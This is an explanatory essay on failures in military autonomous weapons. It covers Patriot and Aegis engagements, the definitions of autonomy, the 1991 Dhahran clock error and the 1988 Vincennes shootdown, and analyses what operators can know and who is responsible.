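# Malfunction, miscalculation and design responsibility in military robots: keeping operators aware and answerable

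## What are military robots, and what do their operators do?

Military robots are machines that armed forces use to scout, clear mines, carry loads or fight while keeping soldiers further from danger. Many are unarmed, but some armed ones can find, choose and attack a target with little human help. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The US Army fielded one of the first, the Patriot air-defence system, in 1984. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the automated features of 28 air-defence systems.

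Most of these weapons still have human operators, but instead of aiming and firing, the operators now watch a screen, check the computer's assessments and step in if one looks wrong. How much they can know, and how much they can do in the seconds available, depends on how other people designed the system.

### One engagement, step by step

On the evening of 23 June 2025, Iran fired a salvo of missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. Most of the people on the base had already left. According to General Dan Caine (2025), in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, about 44 American soldiers stayed with two Patriot batteries, and Qatari Patriot crews joined the fight. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter and up to eight launchers. The American tactical director, a lieutenant of 25 or 26, sat in a command vehicle beside an early-warning operator.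 Outside, a crew of five turned a key to pass control of the missiles to the people inside. The soldiers expected to have about 120 seconds to act.

The machine does almost all of the detection. The radar sweeps the sky, and when an object appears, the system computes its speed, altitude and path to determine whether it is likely to hit a defended place, as Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026) explains. The crew's part comes earlier and is less precise. A Patriot radar watches only one sector of the sky, so someone has to choose which one. At Al Udeid, the order to point the batteries north came as the sun began to set.

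The system then has to determine what the object is (an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile) and whose it is. The US Army handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* gives three options for whose it is: friendly, hostile or unknown. For aircraft, one important clue is identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query to which a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. In the Army manual *FM 44-46*, which covers the version on the portable Stinger missile, a correct reply to the main query marks a friend, and a reply to a second, weaker query marks a possible friend. A wrong reply, or none, means only that the identity is unknown, since neither an enemy bomber nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder would send a coded reply.

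The crew can add information that the radar cannot provide. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes that people bring in outside information, judge whether the object is a valid target and apply the rules of engagement. At Al Udeid the context was fairly clear, since warnings of an Iranian attack had been arriving since morning. Judging a target would be harder if the sky were full of friendly aircraft returning from raids.

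The software then works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, ranks them and shows the operators the result. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a crew that does nothing has allowed it to fire. The Army manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* states that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. Hawley is less comfortable with automatic mode, which he describes as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a crew can influence the engagement short of halting it. He also accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for a person to direct, which makes automatic mode the likely choice against a salvo like Iran's. Caine did not say which mode the crews used.

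Once the computer sends the launch command, the missile leaves its canister, the radar picks it up, and a two-way data link steers it towards the target. The PAC-3, the newer Patriot interceptor, switches on its own seeker near the end and rams the target at high speed. During the flight, the crew can only abort. Caine believed the engagement was the largest by Patriot in American history, and acknowledged reports that something had got through.

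The crew influences this sequence most before the first track appears, when it chooses the sector and mode and learns about the day's traffic. After that, the crew can mainly just refuse an engagement.

The US Army has begun to give Patriot crews access to radars and launchers beyond their own. In November 2026, a battery in South Korea became the first operational American Patriot unit to qualify on IBCS, a network that lets a crew assign a target to any connected launcher using data from any connected radar, according to Portal Obronny's *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army*. The network makes a battery harder to knock out, but it also means that a crew may fire at a target tracked by a radar it does not operate.

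### Categories of autonomy, and the loop

A Patriot battery switched to automatic is an autonomous weapon system under the official American definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines such a system as any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person can still stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the older vocabulary of the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

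| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do | Loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | Choose the individual targets or specific groups that the weapon may engage | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised weapon | The weapon | Monitor it and halt its engagements | On the loop |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | Nothing further after activation | Out of the loop |

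These categories depend much more on the operator's role than on how advanced the technology is. A homing missile with an advanced seeker is semi-autonomous if a person picked its target. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for radar emissions and dives on the source, arguably counts as autonomous.

There is no agreed international definition of autonomy, and specialists use the terms differently. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems in which nobody can intervene, and calls Patriot's automatic mode "near-autonomous". Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost track of what a machine is doing, so an operator whom the manual describes as "on the loop" can be out of it in this sense. Hawley treats an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

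The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also unclear. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published after a presidential memorandum ordered a review of the directive, describes a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a person selected them.

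A single platform can move between categories. The Phalanx, for example, is a defensive gun that uses radar to shoot down missiles at close range. It fires from ships, and the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) covers a version that fires from the ground. Its crew is on the loop if they let it fire by itself at whatever meets its criteria, and in the loop if they set it to wait for a person's command.

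Loitering munitions, explosive drones that circle until a target appears, show the same thing. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself while a person supervises. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. As Just Security points out, forces were using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. That restraint lies partly in procedure, which a commander can change faster than an engineer can redesign the drone.

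A remotely piloted drone can become a semi-autonomous weapon in mid-flight. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian pilots flew small quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its course, recognise targets and detonate after losing its radio link. A person flew the drone while the link held, but if the link broke, the drone became semi-autonomous, carrying out an attack its operator had already chosen. It would have been autonomous if its software had let it pick a new target at that point.

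### Malfunction and miscalculation

A malfunction occurs when hardware or software does not do what its specification requires. In October 2007, a robotic gun in South Africa malfunctioned and fired five hundred explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) cites this case in its study of who is answerable for such weapons.

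A miscalculation is a wrong result from a system that is working as specified. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and shot it down. Hawley describes Patriot's engagement software as "brittle", meaning that its rules make black-and-white distinctions and handle ambiguous cases badly. Such rules can mislabel a radar track even when no part of the battery has broken.

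The difference matters to operators in practice because machines report their own breakdowns far better than their own mistakes. Built-in tests check each Patriot missile before launch. A fault anywhere in the arming sequence keeps the motor from igniting, and the control station's computer automatically displays the defect. The Stinger's IFF similarly produces short beeps for an unidentified aircraft but no tone at all if the set is defective or disconnected. When the software misclassifies a jet, the operator gets no such warning because the software has detected no fault.

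The two are not always easy to tell apart. The directive uses "failure" for both, listing malfunctions alongside coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations. A coding error is a malfunction if the program departs from its specification. But a program can also correctly follow a specification that overlooked some type of aircraft. The wreckage would look the same, but whoever wrote the specification would have to explain the error.

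### What the operator has to know

To catch a miscalculation, a person has to notice that a machine is wrong even when it reports high confidence. The standard account of what this takes is the engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

For the lieutenant at Al Udeid, the first level meant noticing the tracks on the display, their speed and height, the state of the launchers and the early-warning operator's reports. The second meant understanding that the tracks were missiles heading for the base rather than, for example, friendly aircraft returning to it. The third meant predicting where the missiles would land, how many more might follow, and what the batteries would do in the next few seconds if nobody touched a control. At every level the lieutenant had to keep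 track of the weapon as well as the attack, because an officer who understands the attack but is mistaken about the firing mode will be wrong about what happens next.

Nearly all of this knowledge reaches the crew through equipment. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the interface lets operators monitor a weapon and deactivate or override it, and that for remotely controlled systems it also provides the operator's sensory connection with the machine. Soldiers in a closed shelter are not much better placed than remote operators, because they see a symbol and never the object itself. If the software mislabels a friendly jet, they can take in everything on the display, which satisfies the first level, but still fail at the second because the label is wrong, and so brace for an impact that is not coming.

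### Who is responsible, and in what sense

Suppose a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft in this way. The operator gave the order to fire or let the system fire. The operator's commander decided where to put the battery, which mode to use and what the crew could engage without asking. The purchasing authority set the requirements and accepted the system. The manufacturer built and tested it, and a programmer wrote the rules that led it to misidentify the aircraft.

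These people can act decades apart. A soldier at a Patriot console in 2003 inherited earlier decisions about the system's automatic mode. One of the prime contractor's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. The Army fielded Patriot with guidance not to use the mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

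"Responsible" has several meanings here. The broadest is causal responsibility, which everyone in the chain bears because their acts helped cause the harm. Moral responsibility, which concerns blame, is narrower. Royakkers and Olsthoorn hold that people bear it only for decisions they made freely and knowingly, but they count as knowledge whatever a person could reasonably be expected to know. Ignorance therefore does not excuse a commander who never asked how the weapon sorts its targets.

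Criminal responsibility exposes a person to punishment. Prosecutors must ordinarily prove both the act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, which an honest misreading of a radar track often does not show. Civil responsibility, which concerns compensation, usually rests on carelessness, or in some product cases on a defect alone, and courts require less proof, so a company or a state may in principle owe money even where nobody has committed a crime.

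An operator is answerable for a decision if others can fairly ask them to explain and justify it, and if they can fairly bear its consequences. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons will cause harm for which nobody is answerable in this sense, a situation known as a responsibility gap.

Responsibility usually requires knowledge of what is happening and control over it. A weapon's design largely settles how much of each its operator has.

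## In what ways do autonomous weapons fail?

An autonomous weapon can fail because a part breaks, a programmer makes a mistake, a rule is too broad or the weapon meets a situation nobody tested. It can also fail because of how it interacts with other machines, its operator or an enemy trying to fool it. These failures look different from one another at the control station, and several give the operator no sign that anything is wrong.

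### Broken parts and faulty code

The operator usually notices a component fault from a warning, a missing signal or a machine that has stopped responding. The fault can also be obvious to anyone watching. In January 2025, a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter made by Anduril, fell from the sky during US Army training near Hohenfels in Germany, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

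The equipment that reports faults can itself be faulty. Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for tracking and engaging aircraft, ships and missiles. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still has concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in both the system's older main radar and its display, according to its *Aegis Modernization Program* report for fiscal year 2025. A display fault is a particular problem because the crew would rely on the display to learn of other faults.

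A coding error can go unnoticed until particular conditions trigger it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Most do no harm, but some cause serious failures. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down.

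The F-22 pilots knew at once that something was wrong, but a Patriot crew in Saudi Arabia had a harder problem because their computer kept running while its error slowly grew.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded 97 other people, and the Patriot missile defenses in the area did not fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

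Once a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. The radar then processes only the returns from a small region of sky around that position, called the "range gate". If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud; otherwise, the system disregards it. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time shifts the gate.

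The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100..., repeating endlessly. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. Arnold (1996), in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted.

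The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 100 × 60 × 60 × 10, or 3.6 million ticks. Multiplying 3.6 million by 0.000000095 gives an error of about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far the gate would drift as the hours passed:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
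| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target moving at 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the final shift would be about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the outcome. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, after about 20 hours of operation. The battery had been running for five times that long.

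The rounding error alone does not fully explain the miss because, as Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by the same small fraction, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Skeel found that the Army had modified the software during the Gulf deployment to cope with fast missiles, and that one change added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error no longer cancelled.

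The crew probably had very little information to act on. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, an online post summarising an *Aviation Week* article, wrote that the system did not display the Scud, even though the crew had been told of it by voice and data link. This account is second-hand, and its explanation of the cause predates GAO's, but an empty screen would be consistent with a computer that was discarding the radar returns. With no target displayed, the crew had no label that they could reject as wrong.

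On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their batteries, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials assumed that nobody else was running a battery for that long, since the designers had expected Patriot to operate only a few hours in one place. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Rebooting would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

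### Working systems with wrong answers

A classification rule that is too broad leads to a miscalculation, and the operator sees only an ordinary hostile symbol, as with the British Tornado in 2003. The broadest rule is to attack everything. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report that, about two years earlier, a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. The software would also have been following its instructions if they had killed a medic or a farmer.

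Sensors can also deliver accurate data of a kind that nobody tested the system on. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he decided that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He rejected a definite alarm by relying on knowledge of strategy that did not come from the machine.

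When a system makes the opposite mistake and misses an object, its operator has less to question. In July 2025 two employees of Shield AI, an American drone company, flew a Cessna near one of its V-BAT drones to test whether the drone could detect and avoid other aircraft. It did not detect the Cessna, and they had to steer away, according to Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). Anyone relying on the drone's detections would have believed the sky was clear. Reuters did not establish why the drone missed the plane.

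Machine learning introduces further errors. A learned classifier applies patterns it extracted from many examples instead of rules that an engineer wrote. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which researchers found images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but that image classifiers labelled as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Classifiers have improved enormously since then, but a high confidence score still doesn't assure an operator that the label is right, because the score comes from the same learned patterns and can be wrong too.

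Recognition is also harder in war because targets hide. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven, an American targeting platform, identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the outlet that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

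Better recognition would not prevent every strike on a wrong target, because a weapon can fly accurately to coordinates that are themselves wrong. The same article covers the American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, killing at least 168 people by UN and Iranian counts. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings said that officers had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school.

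### How a 99 percent accurate classifier can be wrong two times in three

Suppose a radar picks up 1,000 tracks, 5 hostile and 995 friendly, and the classifier is right 99 percent of the time on both kinds. It will flag nearly all of the hostile tracks, but also 1 percent of the friendly ones, which is about 10. The crew will therefore get about 15 alarms, about 10 of them for friendly aircraft.

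The accuracy figure is the probability that the classifier will label a friendly track correctly. The crew needs to know how likely a track is to be hostile when the alarm sounds, which here is about one in three. The two probabilities differ because the second also depends on the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile to begin with. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same classifier would produce 495 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and the crew could trust its alarms almost completely.

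A figure from a test range crowded with mock enemies is therefore a poor guide to performance in a sky full of returning bombers. Overall accuracy can be especially misleading. In the first example, a device that labelled every track friendly would be right 99.5 percent of the time, more often than the classifier, but it would miss every attack.

Real base rates can be far more lopsided. In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If each sortie had produced one track, a 99 percent accurate classifier would have raised about 410 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. Patriot's true error rate was evidently much lower. But for at least half of the alarms to be genuine, the classifier could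 have mislabeled no more than about one friendly aircraft in 4,500.

A second check helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If IFF also missed only 1 percent of friendly aircraft, the 10 false alarms in the first example would fall to about 0.1. The benefit is smaller if the same cause makes both checks fail, or if the second check is an operator who accepts the label without checking it.

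### Failures in the connections

Machines that work well on their own can still fail when they operate together. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix what they took to be a software problem, a second boat, from a rival manufacturer, hit the first and rode up over its deck. Reuters obtained video of the collision. According to The Maritime Executive (2025), the moving boat appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

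A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. A source told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. In such a case, an operator may see a normal status for each component because the fault is in the communication between them. More than a dozen uncrewed boats also malfunctioned during a Navy exercise in May that year, when sailors warned of a possible threat to life, according to dev.ua, which relayed reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

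When a weapon loses its link to the operator, the operator's screen freezes or goes blank, and what the weapon does next depends on how its designers programmed it. It might stop, return, continue to a target that someone has already chosen, or look for a new one. The operator may not find out which it did until afterward.

Some weapons have no link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the *New York Times*, describes drones with cameras and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for communication. Ukrainian experts believe that a person programmed the destination and that the software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final target there. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded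 before reaching the target. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and investigators, who are a party to the war, although reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. If it is right, no Russian operator could have seen the building in the drone's path or called off the attack.

An enemy can cause any of these failures deliberately. Jamming cuts the link, which the operator will notice. DroneXL (2025) reports that Anduril's drones have struggled against Russian jamming. Spoofing, which means feeding a system false data, is harder to notice because the display looks normal. Scharre adds "behavioral hacking", where an enemy learns how a system reacts and provokes the reaction it wants. The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how an enemy might learn this. Its computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code and see what kinds of target it would attack, which is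 enough to start building decoys.

Hacking is the worst case for an operator, because an intruder may control both the weapon and the information it sends back. In 2015 two researchers showed they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that a system with two properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure quickly sets off another, with little chance to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may still be rare.

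Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Each fault was small and preventable, but their combination caused the accident.

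Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, which are complex, fast and face enemies looking for weak points. He concludes that testing and training can reduce accidents but never eliminate them, and that a person who can halt the weapon limits the damage when an accident happens.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations with remarkably few disasters. They credited learnable habits: treating small anomalies as warnings, checking one another's work, training constantly, and letting whoever knows most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. The space shuttle's software supports their view. Scharre notes that NASA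 used teams of engineers to eliminate the errors in its roughly 500,000 lines of code, though he thinks the method would not work for programs of many millions of lines.

The dispute is hard to settle, partly because Perrow did not predict when accidents would happen, so a long safe record does not refute him. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents and thought they favoured Perrow.

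Dhahran fits high-reliability theory better. One identifiable error had produced measurable symptoms, and the project office had the data two weeks before the attack. An organisation that took small anomalies seriously would have worked out the 20-hour limit and sent it to every battery. But the high-reliability findings may not apply well to autonomous weapons. They describe people who do dangerous work every day and have some time to correct one another. Patriot crews in 1991 had never fought a Scud before, and a weapon that selects its own targets removes people from the step where they might have noticed a problem.

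### What testing can rule out

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions that might affect an autonomous weapon. A system with just 40 yes-or-no conditions has more than a trillion combinations, which would take about 35,000 years to test at one per second. Real weapons have many more conditions, and many of them are not yes-or-no. Testers therefore have to sample, and can overlook something as familiar as the International Date Line.

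Sampling cannot easily rule out rare errors. If a weapon gets through 300 independent trials without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a mistake. Both figures assume that the trials resemble the war. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so even one-in-a-million errors could matter.

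Armed forces often cannot wait for test results. The US Navy took delivery of its first destroyer with the newest version of Aegis in 2023, but does not expect to finish operational testing of it until the 2028 fiscal year. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says it does not yet have enough data to judge whether this version is effective. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a review of the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems, which said the Navy needs a better process for developing them (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

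Learned components make testing harder still. An engineer can read a rule in ordinary software and ask which aircraft might satisfy it by accident, but a neural network has no such rule, so testers mostly have to infer its behaviour from examples. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefields will always be more varied than the data used to build and check these systems. Retraining a network can fix one error and introduce another, so a good test result for one version may not hold for the next. It may also be impossible to say whether a wrong label was a malfunction or a miscalculation, because nobody specified exactly what the network should do with that image.

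Tests are meant to find failures, so a failure during testing is not necessarily a bad sign. Anduril made this argument in November 2025, after Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of its Altius drones had crashed in tests, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. The argument is reasonable if the company learns from each crash and the customer hears about it. Shield AI's V-BAT is more worrying. Reuters found that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded drones in the company's own fleet within 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on that figure, but said its customers had had only 10 mishaps since early 2025. A former product manager alleges that the company falsified or removed data in its crash reports. Shield AI says the claims lack merit.

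### What could people have foreseen?

The failure types differ in what people could have known beforehand, and so in who may deserve blame.

| Failure | What people can usually foresee | Who is best placed to foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | That parts will fail, and roughly how often | Manufacturer and maintainers |
| Coding error | That some errors remain, but rarely which | Programmers, and whoever receives reports from the field |
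| Over-broad rule | Which friendly or civilian objects would satisfy it | Whoever writes or approves the rule |
| Untested sensor conditions | Conditions that are common where the weapon will serve | Testers, and the commander who sends it there |
| Machine-learning error | An error rate on familiar data, but seldom the particular mistake | Developers and testers |
| Interaction between systems | That new combinations will cause surprises | Whoever connects the systems |
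| Lost communications | That links will fail in war | Designers, who choose what the weapon does next |
| Deception or intrusion | That an enemy will try, though often not how | Designers and intelligence staff |

Operators hardly appear in the right-hand column. They can foresee a failure only if someone has told them about it, and the crew at Dhahran had at most a warning that gave no figures.

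Foreseeability also changes over time. In January 1991 an Army official could plausibly have called the clock error unforeseeable. After 11 February that was much harder, because anyone with the Israeli data could have extrapolated the error from 8 hours of operation to 20. Holland Michel proposes that investigators separate known unknowns, such as a classifier's poor performance in fog, from problems nobody had thought to look for, partly so they can assign responsibility for the harm.

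Learned classifiers make this distinction harder to draw, because developers may know how often a classifier errs without knowing when it will err. A developer who measures a 1 percent error rate on friendly aircraft and sells the classifier for use in crowded skies cannot predict which friendly aircraft it will mislabel, but can expect it to mislabel about ten in every thousand.

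## What happened when crews misread automated weapons?

Operators can seldom foresee a failure, but they sometimes have a chance to catch one as it happens. American crews missed that chance in four well-documented shootdowns between 1988 and 2024, when they fired on an airliner, a British jet and two U.S. Navy fighters, believing they were under attack. Official investigators later compared the equipment's recordings with what the crews had believed, almost second by second in the earliest case.

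### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a regular run to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Airlines and Iranian fighters shared the airfield. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser destroyed the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system that recorded the radar track, the IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses.

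Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The radar picked it up over the runway at 900 feet and recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet, at a speed that never rose much above 385 knots. The crew remembered something quite different. Three of the operators gave these altitudes afterwards:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude an operator recalled (feet) |
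|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

Together, the recollections describe an aircraft diving towards the ship. Investigators traced one of them, an altitude of 7,800 feet, to about half a minute after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

Any console displayed the airliner's correct altitude in a text read-out once its operator selected the track. The captain, William Rogers, did not normally use his read-out. He and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, which showed a contact's position and label but could not show its altitude in real time. Rogers had his own screen set to the gunboats. He therefore heard the airliner's altitude over a crowded internal circuit from an adviser who was repeating what a petty officer had called out. The adviser had a read-out directly in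 front of him but did not check it because, he testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

The screens also carried a wrong label, "F-14", which an operator had attached by hand because of a misleading IFF reading. Any aircraft may use IFF Mode III, but Mode II is military, and the airliner sent only a Mode III code. The ship's identification supervisor was also using a separate IFF device that picked up replies from one patch of sky, which he had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his console followed the plane, but the patch stayed at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so the Mode II code he saw may well have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. US intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14. The main Aegis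 computer, which matched each reply to a track, never held a Mode II reply for the airliner.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Aegis gives each contact a four-digit number, and ships share these numbers over a data link. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same plane as 4131, and Vincennes's computer matched the two reports and kept only 4131. About three minutes later a British warship joined the link, and 4474 came back into use for a US Navy strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, Rogers then asked about the contact using its old number. Someone replied that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet, then on its way down to a carrier.

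The tapes partly support this account. A minute or two before the launch, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, while that jet was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445. But the computer dropped 4474 again 40 seconds afterwards, and Fogarty's team dated the first false altitude reports on the captain's circuit to about the time the track disappeared or slightly later. The mix-up therefore explains the speed better than it explains the repeated reports of a descent. Fogarty concluded that there had been no "crossover" of track numbers, meaning that two aircraft never carried the number 4131 at once, but someone could still have asked a question using an out-of-date number. The investigators never settled on an explanation. Fogarty's team also suggested that the petty officer had read out ranges, which were falling, and that listeners took them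 for altitudes, while Navy doctors thought stress had led him to see what he expected.

The ship had very few equipment problems. One console was out of action, a gun had jammed, and the voice circuit kept degrading, which forced operators to switch between two nets. Fogarty found that no fault in Aegis had contributed to the shootdown.

Several people correctly doubted that the aircraft was a threat. One officer saw the contact slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. Two crew members aboard Sides decided it was an Iranian pilgrimage flight and recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain, David Carlson, also judged the plane harmless. Cox writes that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed that the cruiser's crew, with their far more advanced radar,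 had better information than he did.

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time he was also directing the gun battle, and the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited because his crew had detected no radar emissions to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter. Once it came within 10 miles, he had less than a minute. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

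The crew tried to get more information by radio. By Cox's count they broadcast about ten warnings, but none on the air traffic control frequencies the airline pilot was using. Some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so he would have had no reason to answer them even if he had heard them. Rogers and his advisers took his silence as evidence of hostility.

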